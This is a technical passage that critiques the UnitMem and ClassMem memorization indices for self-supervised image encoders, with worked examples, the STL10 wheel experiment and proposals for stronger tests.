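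Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, met this problem when they applied UnitMem to transformers that generate images piece by piece. They took absolute values, which restores the range but changes what the index measures. A unit that is strongly negative for every image except one, and zero for that one, distinguishes that image perfectly, but its score would be close to 0. Wang and colleagues also used the original definition, which has no absolute values, for vision transformers, so the stated range is not guaranteed for those models.

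### Units whose behaviour is known

The table uses hypothetical units to show what the two indices can distinguish. The examples assume 10,000 images, 100 from each of 100 classes, and an active unit has an activation of 1 unless the table gives another value.

| Unit | UnitMem | ClassMem |
|---|---|---|
| Active for every image of one class, silent otherwise | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Active for one image, silent otherwise | 1.00 | 1.00 |
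| Active for one image, 0.1 for all others | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Active for every image of one class, 0.1 for all others | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Active for ten images in every class, silent otherwise | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Averages 1 for one class, with 1.5 for its strongest image, and 0.1 for all others | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The unit in the first row is a perfect class detector and stores nothing about any single image. Its highest activation is 1. Of the other 9,999 images, 99 belong to the same class and also have an activation of 1, so the mean is 99/9,999, or about 0.0099. UnitMem is therefore 0.9901/1.0099, or about 0.98. The 99 images that show the unit is a class detector barely raise the mean, because the remaining 9,900 have an activation of 0.

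ClassMem has the opposite weakness. A unit that is active for only one image has a mean activation of 0.01 for that image's class and 0 for every other class. The difference between these means equals their sum, so the unit scores 1, the same as the perfect class detector.

A little background activity lowers the single-image unit's ClassMem far more than its UnitMem. If the unit has an activation of 0.1 for all the other images, its UnitMem falls from 1 to 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. The mean activation for the image's class is now 0.109, against 0.1 for the other classes, so ClassMem falls from 1 to 0.009/0.209, or 0.04, even though the unit still responds most strongly to the same image.

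With background activity, UnitMem and ClassMem together can distinguish a class detector from a single-image unit. The distinction depends almost entirely on ClassMem, because the two units' UnitMem scores differ by only about 0.01. A high UnitMem score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a unit is selective for one image or for a class.

A unit can also have low ClassMem without memorizing any image. The unit in the fifth row, for example, might detect a red background that appears in a tenth of the pictures of every class. It responds to 1,000 images, yet its scores are almost the same as those of the single-image unit with background activity. If a unit is fully on for a share p of a large set of images and fully off for the rest, its UnitMem is about (1 − p)/(1 + p). This gives 0.90 for a concept present in 5% of images and 0.98 for one present in 1%.

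Even random variation produces a sizeable UnitMem. If a unit's activations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, regardless of the image, the highest activation among 10,000 images will be around 1.96, which gives a UnitMem of about 0.32. The unit's ClassMem is only about 0.03, because averaging over 100 images removes most of the variation.

These cases follow a general pattern. Let M be the activation for the strongest image, A the average for the preferred class, B the average for the other classes and K the number of classes, all of equal size. If both indices use the same activations, ClassMem can exceed UnitMem only when

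$$\frac{M}{A}<1+\frac{A/B-1}{K}$$

This is because ClassMem is higher exactly when A/B exceeds M divided by the mean of the other images, and that mean is at most the overall mean, (A + (K − 1)B)/K.

This condition is strict when there are 100 classes. If a unit is ten times as active for its preferred class as for the others, its highest activation must be less than 9% above its average for that class. The last unit in the table is a good class detector, but its highest activation is 50% above the average, so its UnitMem is higher than its ClassMem. A higher UnitMem is therefore normal for many kinds of unit, and can occur without the unit memorizing a particular image.

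### Self-supervised and supervised units on CIFAR-100

Wang and colleagues used both indices to compare training with and without labels. They trained two ResNet9 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, one with SimCLR and the other with labels. To keep the networks comparable, they stopped the supervised training once its accuracy matched that of a linear probe on the SimCLR encoder, then removed the supervised network's classification layer. They computed UnitMem and ClassMem for every unit in the eight convolutional layers, using 100 images from each class, or 10,000 in total.

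In the SimCLR encoder, most units in every layer had a higher UnitMem than ClassMem, and the averages of both rose only slightly with depth. Units in the first layers of the supervised network also tended slightly toward a higher UnitMem, but most units in its later layers had a higher ClassMem. Wang and colleagues conclude that most units in the self-supervised encoder memorize individual images, while units in the later supervised layers memorize classes.

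They explain the contrast by what each network is trained to do. Supervised training rewards a network for separating classes. They hypothesize that its early layers learn general features useful for many classes, and its later layers learn features specific to a class. SimCLR trains a network to tell individual images apart, which does less to make its units specialize in classes at any depth.

Stronger augmentations during training lowered UnitMem scores, which fits this account. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to greater overlap between the views of different images, which leads the same unit to respond to several of them.

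The result for the later supervised layers is good evidence that units there specialize in classes, because few units would have a ClassMem above their UnitMem by chance. That requires a unit to respond far more to one class than to the others, and quite evenly to the images within that class.

The result for the self-supervised encoder is much weaker evidence of memory for images, because units that respond to a shared concept, units that vary at random, and imperfect class detectors can all have a higher UnitMem than ClassMem. The comparison does show that SimCLR's units are less specialized for classes than the later supervised units. Wang and colleagues rely on a further experiment, with images that share the concept of a wheel, to show that SimCLR's units respond to something unique to one photograph.

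They also suggest that specialization for classes makes an encoder less useful for other data. In a related experiment, they trained a supervised network on CIFAR-100 until it stopped improving and compared linear probes on both encoders:

| Probe data | SimCLR encoder | Supervised encoder |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 65.4% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR10 | 57.6% | 56.7% |
| STL10 | 48.7% | 46.1% |
| SVHN | 59.2% | 58.6% |

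The supervised encoder is ahead on its own training data and behind on everything else, which matches their account. They call the differences significant, but most are within about one percentage point, roughly the reported variation. Only the STL10 gap is clearly larger.

### How many images share a unit's preference

Wang and colleagues tested whether UnitMem depends on the number of images used to compute it. They used a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-100 and samples of different sizes, including 100 random images and 100 images chosen one from each class. The scores did not differ significantly. Although they ran this test for another purpose, it bears directly on how many images a high-scoring unit responds to.

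They present this as a sign that the index is robust. But if most high scores came from units that each respond to a single image, small samples should have given very different results. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so a random sample of 100 has a 1 in 500 chance of including any particular image. When the sample doesn't include its image, the single-image unit with background activity has an activation of 0.1 for every image in the sample, so its UnitMem is 0.

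A unit that scores high on 100 random images must respond strongly to at least one of them. Unless this happened by luck, roughly one training image in 100, or about 500, would activate it to a similar degree. If a larger sample does not raise the score, none of the extra images activates the unit much more strongly. This pattern fits a detector for a class or a fairly common concept better than one for a unique photograph. A class detector scores 1 on a sample with one image from each class and 0.98 on the full 10,000, so its score barely depends on the sample size.

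Kasliwal and colleagues found the same stability in image generators trained on ImageNet. Samples of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the training images gave similar distributions of high-scoring neurons, and they used the 1% sample for their main results. That sample had a 99% chance of missing a neuron that responded to only one training image.

Neither experiment rules out a few units that each respond to one image, since the overall pattern across hundreds of units could hide them. But the stability would be hard to explain if such units accounted for most high scores. One could test this directly by computing UnitMem for the same units on several separate samples. Units that respond to one image would score high on only one sample, while concept detectors would score high on all.

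### The same scores with a different interpretation

*Captured by Captions*, a later study by the same group, shows that a high UnitMem score can lead to opposite conclusions. It compares three vision transformers trained on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes: the image encoder of a CLIP model, a DINO encoder, and a classifier trained to predict several labels for each image. In the lower layers, the DINO encoder had higher UnitMem scores than the CLIP encoder. In the later layers, the CLIP encoder scored higher than the DINO encoder, and the classifier had a very high average, above both.

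The paper interprets the classifier's high scores as memory of individual images. It describes early-layer neurons in supervised networks as responding to groups of images and later-layer neurons as memorizing single images, and it cites the 2024 paper for this. But the 2024 paper describes nearly the opposite pattern, in which early supervised units lean slightly towards single images and most later units memorize classes.

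Both sets of measurements can be correct even though their interpretations conflict, because a perfect class detector has a UnitMem of 0.98 and a ClassMem of 1. A late layer full of such units would have a very high average UnitMem, as in the COCO classifier, and would also have more units with a higher ClassMem, as in the supervised network on CIFAR-100. The COCO comparison reports only UnitMem, so it cannot show whether the classifier's late neurons are selective for single images or whole categories.

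The explanation in *Captured by Captions* for the difference between the networks also suggests that high UnitMem reflects categories rather than single images. Supervised training draws images of the same class together, while contrastive training pushes individual images apart. A classifier's late units should therefore respond to many images of a class. If high UnitMem meant memory of single images, the late layers should have had low scores, but they had the highest.

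The same doubt applies to CLIP. The paper concludes that CLIP's later neurons memorize individual images, but captions provide information about categories much as labels do, and neurons that detect those categories would also raise UnitMem. The results are good evidence that later neurons in CLIP and in the classifier respond to fewer images than DINO's do, but alone they provide little evidence about whether any of those neurons depends on a particular training image.

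### Criticism of selectivity indices

Researchers had raised similar doubts about class selectivity before anyone adapted it to single images. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on the same AlexNet units, using the 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly. In one late layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined had a class selectivity above 0.9. But the preferred class was often missing from the images that activated such units most. The hidden unit with the highest selectivity, 0.94, had only 11 images of its preferred class among the 100 that activated it most.

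They gave an artificial example of the cause, in which a unit that is active for only one image has a class selectivity of 1, just like a unit that responds to every member of a class. Conversely, a unit with high activity for all classes can score only 0.06, even if every image of its preferred class activates it more than any other image does. Real units are often inactive for most images, so the index depends heavily on how many of a unit's activations are zero. In the same late layer, the average selectivity was 0.85 for a unit's preferred class and 0.83 for its second choice. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws.

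Gale and colleagues' most detailed case is a unit that seems to detect monarch butterflies. Its class selectivity is 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activate it most strongly show monarchs. But those 59 are only about 5% of the 1,241 monarch images, and 72 other monarch images do not activate the unit at all. When they lowered the threshold to balance missed monarchs against false alarms, nearly all the images above the threshold showed something else. They concluded that the unit responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

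The last part of this criticism is somewhat harsh, because fewer than one in 500 of the images show monarchs. For such a rare class, even a detector that rarely responds to other images will produce more false alarms than hits. The many monarch images that do not activate the unit are better evidence that it does not detect the whole class.

The butterfly unit is also a useful test of UnitMem. Its activation averages 39.2 for monarchs and reaches 95 for the strongest one. Its class selectivity of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 for non-monarch images. Without augmentations, these figures give a UnitMem of about 0.96, which is higher than the class selectivity. Under the comparison that Wang and colleagues used, the unit would count as memorizing one image, although dozens of monarchs activate it more strongly than almost any other image does.

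A different objection is that selective units may not matter much to a network. Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and found that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicted how much damage its removal did. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR10, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers.

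Removing a unit shows only how a trained network performs without it, and other units may carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss that penalized or rewarded the units' average class selectivity. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop of around two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

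Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class-selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for good classification. They tested only convolutional networks trained with labels, so the conclusion may not hold for self-supervised encoders. Their objection also concerns how useful selective units are, not what they detect. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing units with high UnitMem scores reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, which suggests that those units are useful.

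Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only moved class information from single units into combinations of units by searching each layer for the direction with the highest class selectivity. On average, these directions also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the network had not merely rotated the same representation. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective direction stayed about as selective as before. A network can therefore keep a strongly class-selective direction near its output even when training discourages selectivity in single units.

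## The wheel experiment and the argument that memory goes beyond shared concepts

A unit can have a high UnitMem whether it responds to one photograph or to something that a few dozen photographs share. Wang and colleagues' most direct attempt to distinguish these cases is an experiment on one concept, the wheel. They measured UnitMem on sets of images in which wheels are more or less common, and argued from the result that some units respond to features of individual training images.

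### Three sets of a thousand images

The experiment uses STL10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Three of the classes, trucks, planes and cars, have wheels. Wang and colleagues computed UnitMem for every unit on 1,000 images from all ten classes, then on 1,000 images of trucks, planes and cars, and finally on 1,000 images of cars alone. These are the results for layer 8, the last convolutional layer:

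| Images | Share with wheels | Highest UnitMem | Average UnitMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes | 30% | 0.905 | 0.409 |
| Trucks, planes and cars | Close to 100% | 0.863 | 0.385 |
| Cars only | Close to 100% | 0.870 | 0.397 |

The average scores barely changed, and the difference could be noise, since scores varied by 0.01 to 0.02 over repeated runs. The highest score fell a little more clearly. In all eight layers, it was 0.035 to 0.049 lower for trucks, planes and cars than for all ten classes, then rose slightly for cars alone. Wheels are a poor explanation for this pattern. Planes in flight often show no wheels, so a wheel detector should score lowest on cars alone.

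Wang and colleagues do not name the encoder, but its eight convolutional layers match the ResNet9 used in their other experiments. If the encoder is that ResNet9, layer 8 has 256 units.

### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. A unit that detects wheels would respond about equally to every image with a wheel. On a set of cars, its highest activation would be close to its average, so its UnitMem would fall to almost 0.
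2. On the set of cars, some units still have a high UnitMem.
3. Those units therefore do not detect wheels.
4. They therefore respond to features that are unique to individual training images, and the encoder has memorized those features.

The second step is a measurement. On cars alone, the highest score was above 0.8 in all eight layers. The third step follows if a wheel detector would behave as the first step assumes. The fourth is a much stronger claim, because a unit that does not detect wheels might detect something else that several cars share. It also assumes that the encoder learned the feature from the image in question, although the experiment includes no reference encoder and no comparison with images outside the training set.

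Wang and colleagues state the conclusion firmly, writing that there "must be unique features from the individual images that are still memorized".

### How far a wheel detector would fall

For a unit with an activation of 1 for m of n images and 0 for the rest, the exact form of the earlier approximation is

$$\mathrm{UnitMem}=\frac{n-m}{n+m-2}\approx\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

where p = m/n is the share of images with the feature. With 300 wheeled images among 1,000, a pure wheel detector scores 700/1,298, or 0.54. With 1,000 wheeled images it scores 0.

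The predicted score stays low even if some of the images don't show a wheel. If only 95% of the cars show one, the score is 0.03. If none of the planes do, and planes make up a third of the mixed vehicle set, the score on that set is 0.20. The highest observed scores on the two vehicle sets were 0.863 and 0.870, so an on-off wheel detector cannot account for them.

Real detectors are rarely on-off, however, and the wheels in photographs differ in size, angle and visibility. UnitMem averages over the whole picture, so a wheel that fills half of it counts for more than one in a corner. Some random crops may also cut the wheels off. Wang and colleagues' training crops are only 32 pixels wide, while the original STL10 images are 96 pixels wide, according to Stanford's description of the dataset. When a crop covers the whole picture, a wheel 18 pixels across in the original shrinks to about 6.

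The butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues described in AlexNet illustrates the size of this effect. Its highest activation on monarchs was 95 and its average was 39.2, so the UnitMem of this imperfect detector would fall by only about half, from 0.96 on the full collection to about 0.42 on a set containing only monarchs. Gale and colleagues also examined a unit in VGG-16, another classifier, that was active for 99% of bus images. Its activation averaged 131.9 for buses and 16.1 for other pictures, but this doesn't mean that every bus activated it equally.

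A realistic wheel detector might therefore have a UnitMem of 0.4 on the cars, which is about the average for layer 8. UnitMem depends only on the ratio between the highest activation and the mean of the others. Reaching 0.870 is much harder because the strongest image must activate the unit about 14 times as much as the average car does.

A wheel detector could reach that ratio if its activation grew with the area that wheels cover. If wheels cover 7% of the average car picture and one close-up shows nothing but a wheel, the score is (1 − 0.07)/(1 + 0.07), or 0.87. This would take an extreme picture, and looking at the image that activates the unit most would show whether it is one. Wang and colleagues report only the scores for this experiment, not the images. It is still reasonable to accept their third step, since most wheel detectors would score far lower.

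The encoder may still have wheel detectors. The table gives the highest, lowest and average score in each layer but does not show how individual units' scores change from one set to the next. If six of the 256 units in layer 8 were pure wheel detectors, each one's score would drop from 0.54 to 0 on the cars, and the layer's average would drop by about 0.013. The observed drop of 0.012 could equally be due to chance, so several wheel detectors could lose their high scores without any visible effect on the averages.

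The lowest scores are also inconclusive. In layer 8, the lowest score on cars was 0.024, about what a wheel detector would have, but the lowest score on all ten classes was 0.017. A unit with nearly the same activation for every image could produce both scores.

### Whether one concept is enough

One objection is that Wang and colleagues tested only wheels, while an encoder can learn thousands of concepts. A unit that does not detect wheels might still respond to windscreens, headlights or the overall outline of a car.

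The set of cars answers much of this objection, although Wang and colleagues describe it only as a test of wheels. Nearly every car also has a windscreen and the outline of a car. The score of a unit that responds evenly to either feature, or that detects cars as a class, would fall to almost 0 for the same reason as a wheel detector's. The experiment therefore tests all the concepts that nearly all cars share.

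The wheel experiment does not test concepts that only some cars share, such as being a convertible, being red, standing in snow or facing the camera. Wang and colleagues describe the alternative to memory as recognition of "class-wide concepts", but these traits are neither class-wide nor unique to one photograph, and the fourth step of the argument leaves them out.

### Features that some cars share

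Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cars have an open roof, and a unit has an activation of 1 for those 50 and 0 for the other 950. Its UnitMem is 950/1,048, or 0.906, which is as high as any score in the experiment, including those on all ten classes. The unit detects convertibles and would respond equally well to convertibles the encoder had never seen.

The same formula gives the score for features that more or fewer cars share:

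| Cars with the feature, out of 1,000 | UnitMem |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.91 |
| 70 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.82 |
| 430 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 |

The highest scores on cars ranged from 0.810 to 0.879 across the eight layers. An on-off feature would produce these scores if about 65 to 106 of the cars had it. The average score in layer 8 corresponds to a feature that about 43% of the cars have. All of these scores could therefore occur without a feature unique to a single photograph.

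A unit that responds strongly to only one image can also have a high UnitMem score. If its activation is 1 for one car and 0.05 for each of the other 999, its UnitMem is 0.95/1.05, or 0.905. The convertible detector has almost the same score because the formula uses only the mean of the other activations, not how they are distributed. A mean of about 0.05 can come from 49 other convertibles at full strength or from a faint response to every other car.

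Someone with access to the activations could easily tell the convertible detector from the single-image unit by sorting the cars by activation and looking at the second, tenth and fiftieth. These all have an activation of 1 for the convertible detector, while the single-image unit's activation drops to 0.05 right after the first car. Real units would mostly lie in between, but a plot of the sorted activations would show which description is closer.

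Features this narrow are likely even in an encoder that trains without labels, whether or not they are unique, because any trait that appears in 5% of cars helps SimCLR tell images apart. The overlap between augmented views leads one unit to respond to two cars' wheels, and it should also lead one unit to respond to two open roofs.

### High scores from ordinary variation

Random variation can also produce scores like these, even when a unit responds to no nameable feature. If a unit's activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation that is 40% of the mean, its UnitMem on 1,000 images is about 0.39, close to the layer 8 average on cars. Moderate variation between images is therefore enough to explain the average unit's score.

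An exponential distribution has a much longer upper tail. Small values are the most common, and each further step upwards becomes rarer by the same factor. For activations with a mean of 1, the expected maximum of n values is

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\approx\ln n+0.577$$

For 1,000 images this is about 7.5, which gives a UnitMem of about 6.5/8.5, or 0.76. The calculation treats the activations as random numbers unrelated to the training set, so a unit can score 0.76 on any 1,000 images, whether or not the encoder was trained on them.

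The reported score is also the highest among all the units of a layer, which raises the expected score further. If all 256 units in layer 8 had independent exponential activations, the largest of their 256,000 values would be around 13 times the mean, and the highest UnitMem would be about 0.86. The observed values on the two vehicle sets were 0.863 and 0.870.

If every unit in the layer had exponential activations, the average UnitMem would be about 0.76, nearly twice the observed value. But if only 26 units had them, the highest UnitMem would still be expected to be about 0.83. A few units with long-tailed activations are therefore enough to explain a maximum near 0.87, and such units are common in image networks.

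Gale and colleagues found that exponential-type curves fit the butterfly unit's activations better than a bell curve does. In *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons*, Dong and Hu (2016) recorded how neurons in the last seven layers of VGG, a classifier trained with labels, responded to the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. They computed the kurtosis of each neuron's responses, which rises when a few values lie far from the rest. In six of the seven layers, a few neurons had a kurtosis 10 to 100 times the median, which Dong and Hu interpret as strong sensitivity to a few special pictures. VGG had not trained on those pictures, so this selectivity cannot be memory of them.

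Their convolutional results do not carry over exactly to UnitMem, because they counted each position of a channel as a separate neuron, while Wang and colleagues average over positions. Averaging usually makes activations more even. But the same pattern appeared in the two of the six layers that are fully connected, which have no positions to average over. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) reports something similar for AlexNet and VGG-16, tested on pictures like those in an experiment with monkeys. Some units that were very rarely active accounted for a disproportionate share of the selectivity, while the others were less selective than average.

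These networks learned from labels, and SimCLR might produce different units. But the results show that a trained network can contain units that respond far more strongly to a few unfamiliar images than to others. A high score on training images is therefore evidence of memory only if it exceeds the scores on comparable images that the encoder did not see.

### The first layer has high scores too

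Scores from the earliest layer give another reason for doubt. On cars alone, the highest UnitMem was 0.829 in layer 1, not far below the 0.870 in layer 8. The average was 0.360 in layer 1 and 0.397 in layer 8.

The units in the first layer of ResNet9 are very simple. The layer has 32 units and 896 parameters, so each unit has 28 parameters (27 weights and one constant). The weights apply to a 3 by 3 pixel patch in three colours. Each unit computes the same weighted sum at every position, and UnitMem uses the average over the whole image. It can measure, for example, how much of a picture consists of thin vertical stripes or bright red edges, but not recognize an open roof, let alone a particular car.

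If such a unit is 11 times as active for one car as for the average car, the most natural explanation is that the picture contains an unusual amount of some texture or colour. Any new photograph with as much of it would activate the unit just as strongly, so the score does not show that the encoder stored anything from this picture.

Wang and colleagues instead take high scores in the first layer as evidence that memory occurs throughout the encoder. LayerMem, which uses a reference encoder, unlike UnitMem, also detects some memory in the first layer. But in the ResNet9 trained on CIFAR10, LayerMem more than tripled between layers 1 and 8, while the average UnitMem in the wheel experiment, on all ten classes, rose only from 0.366 to 0.409. LayerMem accumulates from layer to layer and the data sets differ, so the two measures need not rise together. Still, the difference suggests that much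 of what UnitMem measures is present at every depth, regardless of how much memorization occurs in the layer.

### Where the thousand cars came from

The argument concerns training images, so it matters whether the encoder trained on the cars in the test. STL10's splits make this uncertain. According to galilai-group's *STL-10*, a documentation page for the data set, the labelled training split has 500 images per class and the test split has 800. Another 100,000 images have no labels.

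The labelled training split therefore contains only half of the 1,000 cars the experiment needed. If all the cars came from labelled images, at least 500 were from the test split. The encoder may have trained on those too, although Wang and colleagues normally keep test images out of training. If the encoder did not train on them, it could not have memorized them, and a unit with its highest activation for one of them would be a counterexample to the argument.

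The cars could also have come from the unlabelled images. Wang and colleagues trained on 50,000 STL10 images, but the labelled splits contain only 13,000, so at least 37,000 must have come from the unlabelled part unless some images were repeated. To find cars there, someone would have had to sort the images by hand or with a classifier, or trace them to their source. Tracing them is possible in principle because, according to TensorFlow's description of the data set, all the images came from labelled examples in ImageNet. Wang and colleagues do not describe any such step.

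This gap in the description may have a simple explanation. Wang and colleagues supplied their code with the paper, so someone could check which images the experiment loaded. The answer would affect the claim that the high-scoring units respond to training images in particular. It would not affect the argument that these units are not wheel detectors, because a wheel detector should score close to 0 on any set of cars, whether or not they were in the training set.

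### The conclusion that the numbers allow

The result still shows that some units respond strongly to only a small share of images. On the 1,000 car images, the highest-scoring unit in layer 8 had a mean activation of about 7% of its maximum across the 999 images other than the one that activated it most. Activations after a ReLU cannot be negative, so the mean would have been higher if more than 138 of those images had reached half the maximum. At least 860 of the 1,000 cars therefore activated the unit less than half as strongly as the top image did.

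This bound holds whether the unit is on-off or graded, and wherever the images came from. It rules out a uniform response to anything that nearly all cars have, including the class itself. Wang and colleagues are therefore right that UnitMem can pick out units that respond to something narrower than a class-wide concept. Anyone who claims that the units of a SimCLR encoder detect only class-wide concepts has to explain this result.

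The bound allows for anything from one car to more than a hundred. It also applies to only one unit in each layer, because the table does not show how many units have high scores. The highest score therefore cannot support the claim that a significant fraction of units memorize individual images. The average does not support it either, because ordinary variation could easily explain it.

Layer 8's average of 0.4 is also far too high for units that each respond to one image, for the same reason as in the tests with small samples. If every unit in the layer had memorized one random image out of the 50,000 used in training and responded equally to all others, only about five of the 256 units would have their image in a set of 1,000. The layer's average would then be about 0.02.

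The wheel experiment does not rule out a few single-image units among the rest. Evidence for them has to come from other methods, such as intervening on the units themselves. For example, Kasliwal and colleagues halved the weights of the top-scoring neurons in an image generator, after which they could extract 110 training images, down from 672.

### A stronger version of the experiment

A better experiment would keep the basic idea, which is to fill the set with a concept and see whether the score collapses, but choose the concept separately for each unit. Researchers would take a high-scoring unit, look at the 50 images that activate it most, and ask what they have in common. If most of them show open roofs, the next step is to compute UnitMem on open-roofed cars alone. Adding cars that the encoder has never seen would separate the main explanations, as the predicted scores show:

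| What the unit responds to | All classes | Cars | Open-roofed cars | Unseen cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open roofs, on 5% of cars | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| One open-roofed training car, with 0.05 for all other images | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Nothing in particular (exponential variation) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Each set has 1,000 images, and the first three include the training car in the third row. The first two columns of scores correspond to the original experiment, and the open-roof detector and the single-image unit are hard to tell apart there. Their scores differ completely on open-roofed cars and on unseen cars. Real units will have noisier scores, but a gap between 0.9 and 0 should still be detectable.

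The main difficulty is finding the right concept, because people may not notice what 50 images share, especially if it is a texture or a combination of colours. Failure to name the concept would then look like evidence of memory. Testing with near-duplicates avoids some of this problem because nobody has to name the concept. For a unit that responds most strongly to one training photograph of a car, researchers could collect photographs of the same car model from the same angle that were not in the training set. If the unit responds to these as strongly as to the original, whatever it detects is not unique to that photograph.

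That would not rule out memory in the leave-one-out sense, since the encoder may have learned a reusable feature from a single picture. A sharp drop on the near-duplicates would show that the unit is very narrow, but a unit can be narrow by chance, as the long-tailed activations for unfamiliar images show. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the test for units that peak on unseen cars and compare how steeply the activations drop.

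Unseen cars are the simplest addition, and STL10's test split has 800 of them if the encoder did not train on it. The smaller set would make little difference, because exponential variation gives a UnitMem of about 0.76 with either 800 or 1,000 images. If the highest scores on unseen cars were also around 0.87, the high scores in the wheel experiment would not be evidence of memory. If they were clearly lower, the likely reason would be training on the images, as long as the two sets of cars were otherwise alike.

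The data for part of this test may already exist. If the 1,000 cars included both training and test images, researchers could count the units that respond most strongly to a training image. With 500 cars from each split and no memorization, about half of the units should do so. A clear excess among the units with high UnitMem would support Wang and colleagues' interpretation far better than the scores do.

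## Evidence that a selective unit holds a training image

A unit holds a training image only if training on that image made the unit selective for it and deleting the unit removes some of what the encoder retains about the image. Comparing how many units respond most strongly to training cars with how many respond most strongly to unseen cars would test the first condition. Wang and colleagues did not make that comparison, but several of their other experiments provide evidence about one condition or the other.

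### What raises and lowers UnitMem

UnitMem rises as an encoder trains. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet9 with SimCLR on CIFAR10 for 800 epochs and measured UnitMem every five epochs. The average for the last convolutional layer rose steeply at first, then levelled off after the 120-epoch warm-up, during which the learning rate gradually increases. The other layers showed the same pattern.

Any encoder that learns useful features should become more selective, since a detector for wheels or fur responds less evenly than a unit with random weights. The timing of the increase also fits feature learning better than memorization of single images, which builds up late in training. In a masked autoencoder, SSLMem kept rising after loss and accuracy had levelled off, and the déjà vu gap for VICReg more than tripled between 250 and 1,000 epochs. Those encoders used other training methods, so the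 comparison is only weak evidence.

Stronger augmentations during training lower UnitMem, but this could also happen without memorization. The stronger setting turned half of the views grey instead of a fifth and flipped every view upside down. An encoder trained on so many grey views relies less on colour, so a unit that responds to unusual colours would become less selective whether or not it had stored anything. LayerMem, which uses a reference encoder, hardly changed, falling in the last layer from 0.308 with the normal augmentations to 0.300 with the stronger ones. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered both UnitMem and the accuracy of a linear probe.

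Differential privacy is a more direct test because it limits the influence of each image. A training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is differentially private if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one image and any set O of possible encoders,

$$P\big(\mathcal{A}(S)\in O\big)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(\mathcal{A}(S')\in O\big)+\delta$$

where δ is a very small number and a smaller ε means more privacy. Wang and colleagues trained masked autoencoders without privacy, with ε = 20 and with ε = 8. The average UnitMem fell as privacy increased, but some units kept high scores even at ε = 8.

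The formal guarantee does not rule out memorization in those units, because at ε = 8 adding one image may still make an outcome about 3,000 times as likely. In practice, Wang, Kaleem and colleagues found that the procedure reduced average SSLMem by about two thirds at this setting. The units with high scores may hold part of the memorization that remained, or their selectivity may never have depended on any one image. Measuring SSLMem for the images on which these units peak would help distinguish these possibilities. The fall in the average is also hard to interpret because the encoder's accuracy halved, and an encoder that learns fewer features of any kind will probably have less selective units.

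### The match between UnitMem and SSLMem

The closest link between selective units and memory comes from comparing UnitMem with SSLMem. Wang and colleagues computed UnitMem separately on the 50 images with the highest SSLMem and the 50 with the lowest. In the last layer of a ResNet9, UnitMem averaged 0.522 for the most memorized images and 0.248 for the least memorized, apparently for the top tenth of units. A score of 0.522 means that the image that activated a unit most did so about 3.2 times as strongly as the other 49 did on average, compared with about 1.7 times for a score of 0.248.

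The most memorized images are mostly atypical, and that alone could produce the difference in scores. Fifty atypical images vary widely in colour, contrast and composition, so almost any unit will respond to one of them much more strongly than to the rest. Its activations will be closer together for fifty ordinary images, because they resemble one another. An encoder trained on neither set might give much the same scores.

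The results for the other layers support this explanation:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitMem, 50 most memorized | 0.507 | 0.512 | 0.522 |
| UnitMem, 50 least memorized | 0.235 | 0.240 | 0.248 |
| Difference in UnitMem | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.274 |
| Difference in LayerMem | 0.141 | 0.371 | 0.744 |

The difference in LayerMem between strongly and weakly memorized images grows fivefold from the first layer to the last, while the difference in UnitMem stays the same. The UnitMem difference is already at its full size in layer 1, where units respond only to small patterns of colour and brightness. If training on the atypical images had made units selective for them, the difference should be larger in the layers that memorize more. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test that rules out chance, but a difference in visual variety between the two sets of images would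 also give a significant result. They could have checked for this by computing the same scores in the reference encoder, which they needed anyway to find the most memorized images.

A comparison across three data sets raises a similar doubt, because UnitMem seems to follow the variety of the pictures more than the amount of memorization. SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, had fewer units with high UnitMem than CIFAR10 or STL10, and Wang and colleagues note that its pictures are less complex. Yet when Wang, Kaleem and colleagues measured SSLMem on the same data sets, SVHN had the highest average for all four combinations of training method and architecture. With SimCLR, the average was 0.357 for SVHN, 0.339 for CIFAR10 and 0.321 for STL10. These gaps are small, however, and none of the encoders in the SSLMem comparison was a ResNet9.

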